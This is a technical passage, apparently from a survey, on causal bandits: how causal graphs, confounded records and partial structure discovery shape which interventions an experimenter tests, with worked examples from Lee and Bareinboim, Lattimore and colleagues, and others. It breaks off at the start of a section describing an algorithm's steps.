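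These guarantees hold only if the bounds contain the true means. If sampling error puts the best arm's upper bound below its true mean, the cap can keep the learner from identifying that arm as the best. *Efficient Transfer Learning via Causal Bounds* uses the same pruning and capping. Its 2023 analysis treats noisy or misspecified bounds as a separate problem, harder than the case with abundant records and valid bounds.

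### When the graph is unknown

An experimenter who does not know the graph can use the records to narrow it to a Markov equivalence class, given causal sufficiency and faithfulness. Maathuis and colleagues propose computing each variable's effect under every graph in the class. Their method, IDA, assumes linear effects and normal noise. Under a given graph, a variable's effect on Y is then its coefficient in a regression of Y on that variable and its parents, or zero if Y is one of the parents. If the same intervention is best under every graph, the experimenter can act without learning which graph is true.

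Consider three variables A, B and Y, each with variance 1. A and B have a correlation of 0.5, B and Y have a correlation of 0.8, and A and Y are uncorrelated among cases with the same value of B. Three graphs fit:

| Graph | Effect on Y of raising A by 1 | Effect on Y of raising B by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → Y | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| A ← B → Y | 0 | 0.8 |
| A ← B ← Y | 0 | 0 |

In every row, raising B is at least as good as raising A or doing nothing. If raising B is free, the experimenter should do it without investigating the graph further. If it costs 0.1, doing nothing is better under the third graph, so the best action depends on which graph is correct.

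Listing all the graphs is feasible only for small systems. The 2009 implementation could not reliably handle 15 or more variables, so Maathuis and colleagues developed a faster version that looks only at the possible sets of parents for each variable. In one example, three arrows have unknown directions, and four of the eight ways to direct them give valid graphs. The variable of interest has only three possible sets of parents, so three regressions are enough. With 99 candidate causes, the faster version took under three seconds.

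The faster version finds the same distinct values as the full one but doesn't record which of them belong to the same graph. In the A and B example, it would report an effect of 0 or 0.4 for A and 0 or 0.8 for B. These ranges overlap, so the experimenter could no longer tell that raising B is never worse than raising A. Maathuis and colleagues rank variables by the smallest absolute effect in each set, which is a lower bound on the true effect size. Here that bound is zero for both variables, so the ranking can't separate them, although the full table would. This cautious ranking still suits their purpose of picking promising candidates for laboratory tests.

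They applied the method to riboflavin (vitamin B₂) production in the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, using expression levels for 4,088 genes from only 71 samples. At the strictest setting of the independence tests, 77.5 percent of the genes had a single possible effect and none had more than five. About 200 genes stood out as promising targets for modification. Only one of the top ten was also in the top ten from the lasso, a standard regression method for choosing among many variables. The choice of method therefore affects which genes rank highest, but the 2009 results did not include laboratory tests to show which list is better. *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (Nandy, Maathuis and Richardson, 2014) also describes IDA as a tool for designing experiments, since it indicates which genes are likely to have large effects.

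Even if all the graphs in the equivalence class agree on an effect, they can be wrong if the assumptions used to derive the class are false. Suppose X₁ and X₂ have no effect on Y, but one hidden variable influences X₁ and Y and another influences X₂ and Y. Among graphs without hidden confounders, only X₁ → Y ← X₂ fits the observed independences. With unlimited data, IDA would therefore report a single nonzero effect for each variable, although both true effects are zero.

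### Choosing well with a biased estimate

A choice between two actions depends only on which has the higher expected reward, so an estimate can be far off and still lead to the right action. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, make this point about decisions such as whether to show a customer an advertisement. The firm should show it if its effect τ on that customer exceeds a threshold δ that reflects the cost, so overestimating an effect that is already above δ does not change the decision.

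A biased estimate from plentiful records can lead to the right choice more often than an unbiased one from a small experiment, depending on the size of the bias. Suppose the true effect is 3 percentage points and the decision threshold is 1 point. An unbiased estimate with a standard error of 2 points falls below the threshold about 16 percent of the time, leading to the wrong choice. An estimate from confounded records that centres on 2 points, with a standard error of 0.2 points, almost never does. If stronger confounding centres the estimate on 0.5 points instead, it leads to the wrong choice more than 99 percent of the time, and collecting more records makes that error even more likely.

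The bias therefore matters only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. In the drug example, severe cases are 50 percentage points less likely to recover, and they are 60 points more common among patients who took the drug. This shifts the raw comparison against the drug by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, or 30 points. The drug's true advantage is 10 points, so the shift reverses the choice. If the true advantage were above 30 points, the same bias would not change the choice. When severity is hidden, the experimenter can't calculate the shift from the records and has to argue from outside knowledge that no plausible hidden cause is strong enough to reverse the choice.

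Firms often go further and target customers by a quantity other than an effect, such as the probability of buying. Fernández-Loría and Provost tested this on data from the advertising company Criteo, which had randomised advertisements across almost 14 million users. They trained one model to predict the effect of the advertisement and another to predict purchases and similar responses among users who had not seen it. At any given cost, targeting by the second model produced at least as many responses as targeting by the first.

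Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025), in *The Amenability Framework*, explain when this should work. If an advertisement makes buying more attractive by the same amount for everyone, it has little effect on people who have no interest or would buy anyway, and the largest effect on people in between. In their logistic model, the effect rises with the probability of buying until that probability reaches (1 − β)/2, where β is the largest effect the advertisement has on anyone. If β is at most 0.2, this limit is at least 0.4, so when nobody has more than a 10 percent chance of buying, ranking customers by their probability of buying also ranks them by effect.

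The ranking fails if the probabilities extend past that limit, or if the intervention appeals to people in ways unrelated to their initial interest. Fernández-Loría and Loría expect more trouble with offers meant to stop customers from leaving. Firms often target the customers most likely to leave, but discounts tend to appeal more to those already inclined to stay. The approach also assumes that the intervention rarely does harm. *Rank-Learner* (2026) instead trains a model on observational data to rank people directly by effect. This avoids estimating the exact sizes of the effects, but still requires records of all the common causes.

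All of these methods are for deciding whom to treat with a given intervention. Using them to choose among different interventions is harder to justify, because each intervention may have its own confounders, and a bias that affects one but not another can easily change how they rank.

### Observing more or intervening now

Even when an effect is identifiable, estimating it takes records, which cost money. In *Optimal Observation-Intervention Trade-Off in Optimisation Problems with Causal Structure*, Hammar and Dhir (2023) ask when an experimenter with a fixed budget should keep observing and when they should intervene. In their prostate cancer example, a screening test costs about $40 and surgery about $34,720. The gap is much smaller for high cholesterol, where a blood test costs $51 and statins cost $139.

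In Hammar and Dhir's setting, the causal graph is known but the equations are not, and the aim is to minimise Y. At each stage, an existing optimisation algorithm proposes an intervention on one of the possibly optimal sets of variables. The experimenter can carry it out or, if its effect is identifiable, collect another observation and estimate the effect from the observational data. Hammar and Dhir treat this choice as an optimal stopping problem, in which observing means continuing and intervening means stopping.

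The state S is all the data collected so far. Each observation costs c and adds one record, which the algorithm simulates from its current model when it plans ahead. The reward for stopping, r(S), increases with the information gained about the effects of interventions and with how good the proposed intervention looks. It decreases with the cost of intervening, and it includes a penalty that is large while the observations cover only a small part of the possible range. The experimenter should intervene as soon as

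r(S) ≥ E[r(S with one more observation)] − c

If successive observations would raise the reward for stopping by 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and each costs 0.6, the experimenter should collect two and then intervene.

Hammar and Dhir prove that looking only one step ahead is optimal here if observations yield less information as data accumulate and the optimisation algorithm explores less as it learns. Under these assumptions, once another observation is not worth its cost, no later one will be. Looking only one step ahead is risky in general, because some experiments are valuable only in combination. In their tests, Hammar and Dhir also use the rule as an approximation where the assumptions fail.

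"Optimal" refers to the reward they define, whose component weights they tuned by cross-validation. The information term also counts knowledge about interventions the experimenter will never choose, so the rule does not compute the value of information for the final decision. It plans only one intervention ahead.

The experimenter can also save resources by measuring fewer variables. Hammar and Dhir define a minimal observation set as a smallest set of variables from which the effect of a given intervention can be computed. For the chain X → Z → Y, the set for an intervention on Z is Z and Y. If a latent confounder links X and Y, the experimenter must also measure X and adjust for it.

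The main benchmark is the chain X → Z → Y, with Z = e^(−X) and Y = cos(Z) − e^(−Z/20), plus noise in each. Observing costs 0.25 per variable and intervening costs 16 per variable. The budget is 300, enough for 18 interventions on Z or nearly 600 observations of Z and Y. The best intervention sets Z to −3.20 and brings Y down to −2.17. A standard algorithm for causal Bayesian optimisation, which decides at random when to observe, made only three observations and spent most of its budget on interventions. With the stopping rule, it spent most of the budget on observations. Both versions found the best intervention, but the one with the stopping rule did so at a lower average cost.

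Observing without intervening failed on the chain, even though the effect of Z is identifiable. Since e^(−X) is always positive, Z falls to its best value, −3.20, without intervention only when its noise is more than six standard deviations below the mean, so the observational data contain essentially no cases near that value. On a second synthetic benchmark, which has six variables, observing without intervening did as well as the stopping rule, and both beat the alternatives.

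The advantage was small in a simulation of aspirin and statin doses for lowering prostate-specific antigen, a marker used in cancer screening. The best choice there is no aspirin and the maximum dose of statin, and algorithms find such extreme values after a few interventions anyway. The rule also slowed another algorithm, designed for low cumulative regret, when observations on the chain were expensive. Each comparison used only three random seeds, so the small differences could be due to chance.

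### Pooling records with live trials

An experimenter who starts with records of past choices can treat them as earlier rounds if no hidden cause influenced those choices and conditions have not changed. *Gaussian-Width Bounds for Offline-to-Online Linear Bandits* (2026) cites earlier proofs that a form of UCB that pools records and live trials in this way is optimal for ordinary bandits. The paper studies linear bandits, where each arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features. The records may determine some weights well and leave others uncertain. Existing guarantees for this case are loose because they overstate the prediction error. The paper derives a tighter bound on that error and uses it to design an algorithm that combines the records with live trials and eliminates arms in phases.

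Pooling confounded records can be much worse than discarding them. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 records of each treatment from the drug example that don't include severity, and plans to treat 10,000 more patients using UCB with the margin √(2 log T / n). If averages stay close to their expected values, the clinic withholds the drug from about the first 4,450 patients because the records make it look 20 points worse, and about 445 fewer of them recover than if they had taken it. Without the records, the same method would withhold the drug from only about 900 of the 10,000 patients.

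*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simulation to compare learners that pool confounded records, ignore them, or use them only to compute bounds. The learner that pooled the records did worst. The learner that used bounds did at least as well as the one that ignored the records, and it settled on the best arm almost immediately when the worse arm's upper bound was below the best arm's true mean.

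Starting from an offline estimate is safe if the user knows how wrong it might be. *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting* (2026) proves a regret bound for a method that starts this way and then learns from live promotions. The bound includes a warm-start term, and the proof requires the user to supply a limit on the offline estimate's error that holds with high probability. A standard error from confounded records can't serve as that limit, because it measures only sampling noise. In the drug example, it would shrink towards zero as records accumulated, while the estimated difference would stay 0.30 away from the true one.

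## Where to intervene when the causal graph is known

When records don't settle which intervention to choose, the experimenter has to run trials. With n variables that can each take K values, the experimenter can leave each variable alone or set it to one of its values, which gives (K + 1)ⁿ possible interventions, or arms. Ten binary variables give 59,049 arms. A known causal graph shows that most of these arms can never be uniquely best, and it lets the experimenter use a trial of one arm as evidence about others.

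### Setting the parents of the reward

Under causal sufficiency, the experimenter needs to consider only the arms that set all parents of the reward. The reward's equation is Y := f(Pa, U), where Pa denotes the parents and the noise U is independent of them. Let g(p) be the expected reward when the parents have the values p. Whatever the experimenter does, the parents end up with some values, so the expected reward of any arm a is a weighted average of g:

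E[Y | do(a)] = Σ_p g(p) · P(Pa = p | do(a))

A weighted average of g(p) values can't exceed the largest one, which the experimenter reaches by setting the parents to the p that maximises g. If three of the ten binary variables are parents, eight arms remain. The worst-case regret bound grows with the square root of the number of arms, so the bound falls by a factor of about 86.

Lee and Bareinboim, in *Structural Causal Bandits* (2018), simulate a system of this kind. Two variables, Z₁ and Z₂, influence X₁ and X₂, which are the parents of the reward. The reward is 1 whenever X₁ and X₂ are both 1, and otherwise it is 1 with probability 0.58. Setting both parents to 1 guarantees the reward. Setting only Z₁ and Z₂ gives an expected reward of at most 0.71. Setting X₁ as well raises that to 0.86, but X₂ is still partly random.

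Lee and Bareinboim prove the result under a weaker condition than causal sufficiency. They assume only that the reward shares no latent confounder with any variable upstream of it, so the result still holds when other variables share latent confounders with each other.

### How a hidden cause changes the best target

If the reward does share a latent confounder with an upstream variable, setting the parents can be a mistake. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* shows this with the model

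X₁ := U₁, X₂ := X₁ ⊕ U₂, Y := X₂ ⊕ U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are independent fair coins, and a ⊕ b ("exclusive or") is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they are equal. The only parent of Y is X₂, and U₂ is a latent confounder of X₂ and Y. Left alone, X₂ carries U₂ into the reward's equation a second time, and the two copies cancel, so Y always equals X₁.

| Arm | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 |
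| Set X₁ to 0 | 0 |
| Set X₁ to 1 | 1 |
| Set X₂ to 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| Set both, in any combination | 0.5 |

Setting X₂ breaks the cancellation and makes the reward a coin flip. Without intervention, X₂ adjusts to the unobserved U₂, and no fixed value of X₂ can replace that adjustment. The argument for setting the parents fails here because g is no longer the same function under every arm. When X₁ is 1 and X₂ is 0 without intervention, U₂ must be 1, and the reward is certain. When the experimenter sets X₂ to 0, U₂ could be either 0 or 1.

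However, X₁ is not the better target in every system with this graph. If the reward's equation is Y := X₂ + U₂ instead, the graph stays the same, but setting X₂ to 1 gives an expected reward of 1.5, while setting X₁ gives 1. The experimenter has to try both variables to find out which kind of system it is.

### Minimal and possibly optimal sets

Even so, the graph rules out five of the nine arms in the table, leaving the four that set a single variable. Once X₂ has a fixed value, X₁ no longer affects the reward, so the four arms that set both variables duplicate the two that set only X₂. Doing nothing is also unnecessary. X₁ and the reward share no hidden cause, so the expected reward is the same whether X₁ happens to be 1 or the experimenter sets it to 1. The expected reward from doing nothing is therefore an average of the expected rewards of the two X₁ arms and can't exceed the higher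 one.

Lee and Bareinboim turn these two reductions into general definitions. A set of variables is a minimal intervention set if no smaller subset gives the same expected reward in every model with that graph. This holds exactly when each variable in the set has a directed path to the reward that avoids the others. In the example, {X₁, X₂} fails because the only path from X₁ runs through X₂. The empty set, which means not intervening, always qualifies.

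A minimal intervention set is possibly optimal (a POMIS) if, in at least one model with that graph, its best setting gives a strictly higher expected reward than the best setting of every other minimal set. The example has two POMISs, {X₁} and {X₂}. Other sets can match the expected reward of the best POMIS but never exceed it.

### Finding the sets on a graph

Checking the definition directly would mean searching through every possible model, so Lee and Bareinboim give a procedure that uses only the graph. It starts from the reward and the variables upstream of it, and has three steps:

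1. Start a "territory" that contains only the reward.
2. Add every variable that shares a latent confounder with a member of the territory, and every variable downstream of a member. Repeat until there is nothing to add.
3. Take the parents of the territory's members that are not themselves in the territory. These form its border, which is a POMIS.

Their example graph has five variables, here labelled A to E, and the reward Y. The arrows are A → C, B → E, D → E, B → Y, C → Y and E → Y. Latent confounders link D with Y and C with E. Starting from Y, the experimenter adds D, which shares a confounder with Y, then E, which D causes, and then C, which shares a confounder with E. The territory is now {Y, C, D, E}, and its outside parents are A and B. So {A, B} is a POMIS, even though A is not a parent of the reward.

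Inside the territory, hidden causes may keep variables matched in a way that raises the reward, as U₂ did above, and intervening on those variables can destroy the match. No hidden cause links the territory to the border. A border variable therefore affects the reward the same way whether its value arises naturally or the experimenter sets it, so the best setting of the border is at least as good as doing nothing.

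To find the remaining sets, the experimenter removes all arrows and confounding links into the variables chosen for intervention, then repeats the procedure on the resulting graph.

| Variable set first | Territory | Border |
|---|---|---|
| None | Y, C, D, E | A, B |
| C | Y, D, E | B, C |
| D | Y | B, C, E |
| E | Y | B, C, E |

Lee and Bareinboim prove that a set is a POMIS exactly when intervening on it and then running the procedure returns the same set. Their algorithm skips redundant checks, so it needs only the four graphs in the table out of a possible 32. With binary variables, the three sets give 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 arms out of 243. The last set is the parents of Y, which are always a POMIS because setting all of them cuts every hidden link between the reward and the variables upstream of it.

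For some graphs, knowing the structure doesn't reduce the number of arms. Suppose the reward has n parents that don't influence one another, and each shares a separate latent confounder with the reward. Whichever parents the experimenter sets, the others are in the territory and the chosen ones form its border. Every subset of the parents is therefore a POMIS, and all (K + 1)ⁿ arms remain.

### Four strategies compared

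Lee and Bareinboim tested the shorter list in three simulated systems with binary variables. The first is the system with Z₁ and Z₂ described above, the second has the graph of the exclusive-or example with extra noise in the equations, and the third has the five-variable graph. They compared four strategies: playing only POMIS arms, playing the arms of all minimal intervention sets, playing every arm, and always setting every variable at once. The table gives the number of arms and the average cumulative regret over 300 runs. The regrets in the first row come from a version of UCB, and the rest come from Thompson sampling, which plays each arm with the probability that it is the best given the data so far.

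| System | Rounds | POMIS only | Minimal sets | Every arm | All variables at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No latent confounders | 1,000 | 4 arms, 3.0 | 49 arms, 48.0 | 81 arms, 72 | 16 arms, 12 |
| Exclusive-or graph | 1,000 | 4 arms, 16.1 | 5 arms, 21.4 | 9 arms, 42.9 | 4 arms, 272.1 |
| Five variables | 10,000 | 16 arms, 91.4 | 75 arms, 472.4 | 243 arms, 1,469.0 | 32 arms, 2,784.8 |

Regret fell roughly in proportion to the number of suboptimal arms. In the five-variable system, playing every arm led to 16.1 times as much regret as playing only POMIS arms. If each list contains one best arm, the full list has 242 suboptimal arms and the POMIS list has 15, which is also a ratio of about 16.1. *Regret Analysis of Bandit Problems with Causal Background Knowledge* (2019) proves a lower bound that explains why trying all interventions can lead to so much regret.

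Setting every variable at once did reasonably well in the system without latent confounders, because it includes setting the parents. In the other two systems, it never played the best arm. The equations of the five-variable system imply that the best arm has an expected reward of about 0.80, while no arm that sets all five variables exceeds 0.54. The strategy can't choose the best arm, so it loses at least 0.26 in expected reward per round, however long it runs.

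Lee and Bareinboim chose equations in which the effects of the hidden causes cancel unless someone intervenes, so the simulations show how large the loss can be but not how common it is. If hidden causes matter little, setting the parents may be best, and setting everything at once will find the right values. An experimenter who doesn't know which case applies needs the longer list of POMIS arms.

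### Learning about several arms from one trial

The methods so far use the graph to shorten the list of arms but still learn about each arm only by playing it. Lattimore and colleagues instead use the graph to share information between arms. They analyse a "parallel bandit", in which N binary variables independently influence a binary reward and the experimenter can set at most one of them per round, as in the farmer example. The argument for setting all the parents doesn't apply here, because the experimenter can't do so. There are 2N + 1 arms, including doing nothing.

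In this graph, nothing influences both a variable and the reward, so the expected reward from setting Xᵢ to j equals the average reward in rounds where Xᵢ happens to be j. A round without intervention gives every variable a value, so it provides evidence about N arms at once. However, it rarely provides evidence about arms whose values are rare. The algorithm therefore observes without intervening for the first half of the T rounds, then divides the second half equally among the arms whose values were rare.

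Lattimore and colleagues measure how hard a problem is by a quantity m. It is the smallest τ, from 2 up to N, for which at most τ variables take one of their two values with probability below 1/τ. If every variable is 1 half the time without intervention, m is 2, and if every variable is always 0 without intervention, m is N.

This definition balances the two halves of the experiment. A value with probability at least 1/m appears at least about T/(2m) times in the first half. At most m values are rarer, so each of those gets at least T/(2m) trials in the second half. Every estimate then has an error of order √(m/T). Lattimore and colleagues prove that the algorithm's simple regret is also of this order, up to a logarithmic factor, and that no strategy can do better in the worst case. Algorithms that ignore the graph have worst-case simple regret of order at least √(N/T).

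Suppose a grower tracks 20 on/off conditions in a greenhouse and has 400 batches of seedlings for experiments. Eighteen of the conditions are on in 40 percent of batches, and the other two in only 1 percent. Here m is 3. In 200 batches without intervention, each of the 18 common conditions is on about 80 times and off about 120 times, so the grower does not need to set them. The two rare conditions are on only about twice each, so the grower uses the remaining 200 batches to switch them on, 100 times each. Every arm ends up with about 80 observations or more, compared with fewer than 10 if the grower divides the 400 batches equally among the 41 arms.

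The algorithm ignores rewards when it allocates trials, so it keeps testing rare values that are clearly bad. When m was close to N in the simulations, it did worse than Successive Rejects, a standard method that drops the least promising arms as it goes.

Lattimore and colleagues give two examples of why observing first can fail in other graphs:

- In a chain where each variable copies the one before it and the first is naturally 0, doing nothing reveals nothing about setting a variable to 1. However, setting the first variable to 1 sets all the others to 1 as well, and so reveals the reward of all these arms at once.
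- If X₁ and X₂ both affect the reward and X₂ always copies X₁, passive data never contain the cases with X₂ = 1 and X₁ = 0 that adjusting for X₁ requires, even if X₂ is often 1.

For general graphs, Lattimore and colleagues choose arms at random from a fixed mixture and use every trial to estimate the reward of every arm. If the observed values of the reward's parents are twice as probable under arm a as under the mixture, the trial's reward counts double in the estimate for a. The algorithm discards trials with very large weights because they would make the estimate unstable. A version of m again determines the regret, and with the best mixture this version of m is never larger than the number of arms. However, the experimenter must know in advance how each arm affects the parents of the reward, which Lattimore and colleagues call a somewhat limiting assumption.

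Later methods learn these probabilities during the experiment. *Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution* (2026) covers the case where an action affects the reward only through an observed intermediate variable Z. It estimates the effect of each action on Z and the effect of Z on the reward from the same trials. Because the interventions are hard, a latent confounder of the action and the reward doesn't bias these estimates. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) treats the conditional probabilities of a graph without latent confounders as the unknowns, so a trial of one arm can improve the estimates for others. Its method beat causal and non-causal baselines on synthetic tasks, but its general regret bound doesn't capture the benefit of sharing information between arms, which varies from problem to problem.

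### A wrong graph, soft interventions and fixed variables

These savings depend on a correct graph. If the experimenter overlooks the latent confounder in the exclusive-or example, {X₂} appears to be the only POMIS, and the experimenter loses 0.5 per round indefinitely. Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu (2024) prove in *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* that overlooking any latent confounder between the reward and a variable upstream of it removes at least one POMIS from the list.

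Including a link that doesn't exist is a less serious mistake than leaving out one that does. Park and Lee explain in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) that a link in the graph means only that an influence is possible, while a missing link is a firm assumption that there is none. An unnecessary link can therefore add arms to the list but can't exclude every best arm. If the confounder in the exclusive-or graph didn't exist, including it would mean testing four arms instead of two. Park and Lee also extend the POMIS approach to graphs known only up to Markov equivalence.

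The results about POMIS also assume hard interventions. In the exclusive-or example, no fixed value of X₂ gives an expected reward above 0.5. But an experimenter who flips the natural value of X₂ whenever X₁ is 0 gets a reward of 1 every time. This soft intervention keeps the influence of U₂ on X₂, so the two copies of U₂ still cancel. Park and Lee consider another kind of action that is not on the standard list, in which different parts of a system receive different versions of the same input. Their method requires the experimenter to specify which of these actions are physically possible.

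Finally, the experimenter may not be able to set every variable. Lee and Bareinboim (2018), in *Structural Causal Bandits with Non-manipulable Variables*, remove the variables that cannot be set from the graph before looking for POMIS. Arrows that ran through a removed variable now run directly between its neighbours, and a removed common cause becomes a latent confounder. This can change which variables are worth setting, even if the experimenter has measured all of them. Suppose weather affects both irrigation and crop yield, and irrigation affects yield. If the farmer could control both weather and irrigation, the best choice would be to set both. Since nobody can set the weather, the redrawn graph has a latent confounder between irrigation and yield, and letting the irrigation system respond to the weather may produce a better yield than any fixed amount of water.

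*On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) combines such restrictions with data from other environments. Park and Lee develop this approach further by using the data to bound each arm's reward. A bandit algorithm can then use these bounds as it would bounds from confounded records.

When there is more than one reward, a single best arm may not exist. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2026) gives an example with two rewards. Setting a variable to 0 yields expected rewards of 0 and 1, setting it to 1 yields 0.5 and 0, and doing nothing yields 0.25 and 0.25. Neither intervention beats doing nothing on both rewards, but choosing between the two interventions by a fair coin flip averages 0.25 and 0.5, which matches doing nothing on the first reward and beats it on the second. The paper also shows that an earlier extension of the POMIS procedure to several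 rewards lists some intervention sets that can never be optimal, and gives a corrected procedure.

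## Which parts of an unknown graph must be learned

An experimenter who does not know the causal graph can't use it to shorten the list of arms. Many methods therefore learn part of the graph first, then run an ordinary bandit algorithm on the arms that could still be best. Trials used to learn the graph count towards regret, so these methods should learn only as much as the bandit algorithm needs. Under causal sufficiency, they need to learn only the reward's parents.

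### Searching a tree for the reward's parent

*Causal Bandits with Unknown Graph Structure* (Lu, Meisami and Tewari, 2021) studies systems in which exactly one of n variables directly affects the reward. Each variable has K possible values, and each arm sets one variable to one value, so there are nK arms. There are no latent confounders, and the experimenter knows the graph's Markov equivalence class from plentiful observational data.

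In the simplest case, the graph is a tree whose arrows all point away from a single root. The observational data show which variables are linked but not which way the arrows run. Setting a variable X to each of its values then answers two questions:

- If the average reward changes, X is either the reward's parent or upstream of it.
- Any neighbour of X whose distribution changes is downstream of X. Since no variable in the tree has two parents, this also fixes the direction of every arrow further down.

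If intervening on X does not change the reward, the experimenter can discard X and everything downstream of it. How many variables this removes depends on the choice of X. In a chain from X₁ to Xₙ where X₁ is the reward's parent, an experimenter who starts at Xₙ and works backwards will test all n variables. Lu and colleagues choose a central node, which splits the other candidates into branches that each contain at most half of the total. Only one branch can be upstream of the central node, so if the reward does not change, the experimenter can discard at least half of the candidates.

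In one example, the reward's parent is X₇. Setting X₂ leaves the reward unchanged, which eliminates X₂ and everything below it. Setting X₃ changes the reward, which eliminates X₁, the variable above it. Of X₃'s two children, only X₇ affects the reward, so the search ends there and UCB then chooses among the K values of X₇.

The search intervenes on at most about (2 + d)·log₂ n variables, where d is the largest number of neighbours of any variable. For 1,000 variables with at most three neighbours each, that is about 50. With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors that do not involve n, the regret is of order

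K · max(1/Δ², 1/ε²) · d · (log n)² + √(KT)

Here ε is a lower limit on the effect of a variable on any variable it directly causes. Δ is a lower limit on how much setting the reward's parent, or anything upstream of that parent, affects the reward. An ordinary bandit algorithm has regret of order √(nKT), so for 1,000 variables the part of the regret that grows with T falls by a factor of about 32.

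The search itself can take many trials. With binary variables, ε = Δ = 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, the formula allows about 4 million trials for the 1,000 variables. If every trial lost the maximum reward of 1, √(nKT) would not reach the same total until about 8 billion rounds. Both figures are worst cases, so the search may become worthwhile much sooner, but the guarantee alone does not justify searching in a short experiment.

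The method also covers forests, in which the arrows of unknown direction form several separate trees. The algorithm searches the trees one by one, so the search takes longer when there are more of them. For a wider class of graphs, it searches over cliques, groups of variables that are all linked to one another, and then runs UCB on every variable in the clique that contains the parent. The cliques must form a tree in which no clique has two parents. Otherwise, one intervention may no longer eliminate half of the candidates, and the search may have to try a number of variables proportional to n.

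Lu and colleagues also prove that the limits ε and Δ are necessary. If direct effects can be arbitrarily weak, every algorithm has worst-case regret of order at least √(nKT), so none can improve on an ordinary bandit algorithm by more than logarithmic factors. The same is true if direct effects are strong but variables upstream of the reward can have arbitrarily weak effects on it.

### Searching without the equivalence class

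Konobeev, Etesami and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Bandits without Graph Learning*, do not assume that the experimenter knows the equivalence class. To find the reward's parent, their randomised parent search picks a candidate X at random, sets it to each of its values, and records which other variables change. If the reward does not change, the algorithm discards X and everything downstream of it. If the reward changes, the algorithm searches only the candidates downstream of X, and returns X if none of them is the parent.

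For a single parent P, the expected number of variables on which the algorithm intervenes is exactly

E[N] = Σ_X 1 / |(A(P) △ A(X)) ∪ {X}|

where A(X) contains X and everything upstream of it, and △ picks out the variables that belong to exactly one of the two sets. To see why, put all the variables in random order. The algorithm reaches X only if X comes before every other variable in the set in the denominator, because an intervention on any of those would already have eliminated X. In a set of size s, X comes first with probability 1/s.

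For a chain of 100 variables, the formula gives about 6 interventions if the parent is at the top and 9 if it is in the middle. If the parent instead has 99 children that affect nothing else, the algorithm has to try all 100 variables, because testing one child reveals nothing about the others.

Learning the equivalence class from observational data can greatly reduce the number of trials, even when the data leave the reward's parent completely undetermined. In a binary tree with 1,023 variables and the reward's parent at the root, the random search intervenes on about 136 variables on average, while the method of Lu and colleagues, which uses the equivalence class, needs at most about 50. With about a million variables, the figures are roughly 59,000 and 100. Konobeev and colleagues prove that the random search's expected number of interventions matches a lower bound for any algorithm that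 sets one variable at a time without prior knowledge of the graph.

The random search also needs a stronger assumption about effect sizes. Lu and colleagues assume a minimum size for direct effects, whereas Konobeev and colleagues also need one for indirect effects, because their algorithm must identify every variable downstream of X. Effects usually fade along a chain. If each link passes on half of the effect, a variable five links away receives 1/32 of it, and detecting that takes about 1,000 times as many trials as detecting the full effect. Konobeev and colleagues suggest that a minimum for nearby variables might be enough, but they leave this as a hypothesis.

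If the reward has several parents, the algorithm finds them one at a time, starting with one that has no other parent of the reward downstream of it. It then holds the parents it has found fixed while it looks for the next. It repeats each test for every combination of their values, so the cost grows quickly. With p parents, the search contributes regret of order

max(1/Δ², 1/ε²) · K^(p+1) · E[N] · log(nKⁿ/δ)

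where δ is the allowed probability of failure. UCB on the Kᵖ settings of the parents adds the rest. The last factor contains n·log K, so this bound grows at least in proportion to n, even for graphs where the search tries only a handful of variables.

### Which hidden causes change the list of arms

With latent confounders, the experimenter needs the full list of possibly optimal sets (POMIS), which depends on where the confounders are. However, Elahi and colleagues show that some confounders have no effect on the list. Their example compares a true graph over V₁, V₂, V₃ and the reward Y with versions that each omit one confounder:

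| Confounder omitted | Sets on the list | Sets lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | {}, {V₁}, {V₂}, {V₃}, {V₁, V₂} | None |
| Between V₂ and Y | {}, {V₂}, {V₁, V₂} | {V₁}, {V₃} |
| Between V₁ and V₂ | {}, {V₁}, {V₂}, {V₁, V₂} | {V₃} |
| Between V₁ and V₃ | {}, {V₁}, {V₂}, {V₃}, {V₁, V₂} | None |

One graph that produces exactly these lists has the arrows V₃ → V₁ → Y ← V₂, with latent confounders linking V₂ and Y, V₃ and Y, V₁ and V₂, and V₁ and V₃. Suppose the experimenter sets V₃. The territory starting from Y then includes V₂, which shares a confounder with Y, and V₁, which shares one with V₂. Its border is {V₃}, so {V₃} is on the list. If the experimenter's graph omitted the confounder between V₁ and V₂, V₁ would fall outside the territory and become the border, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that setting V₁ is always at least as good as setting V₃.

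The confounder between V₁ and V₃ makes no difference. If the experimenter sets either variable, the confounding between them disappears. If the experimenter sets neither, V₃ is in the territory because it shares a confounder with Y, and V₁ is in it because it is downstream of V₃.

Elahi and colleagues turn this into a rule for choosing which pairs to test. The experimenter first tests whether each variable upstream of the reward shares a confounder with the reward. For each upstream variable Z that does not, the experimenter works out the territory that would result from setting Z's parents and every variable already found to share a confounder with Z, then tests Z only against members of that territory. Any newly found confounder can change the territory, so the experimenter repeats this step until no untested pair qualifies. The other pairs need no test because any confounder between them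 would link variables that enter the territory together anyway.

In the example, the experimenter runs three tests in the first step and finds that V₁ shares no confounder with Y. Setting its parent V₃ gives the territory {Y, V₂}, so the experimenter tests V₁ against V₂ and finds the confounder. Setting V₂ as well reduces the territory to Y, and the experimenter stops after testing four of the six possible pairs.

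If *a* variables are upstream of the reward, the number of tests ranges from *a* to *a*(*a* + 1)/2, or from 20 to 210 for 20 variables. If all 20 are parents of the reward and don't influence one another, 20 tests are enough when every parent shares a confounder with the reward or none does. The worst case is a chain of confounders linking the reward to the first parent, the first parent to the second, and so on. Each discovery then adds only one variable to the set linked to the reward by confounders, and that variable must be tested against those not yet in the set.

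### The cost of discovery

The complete algorithm of Elahi and colleagues has four steps:

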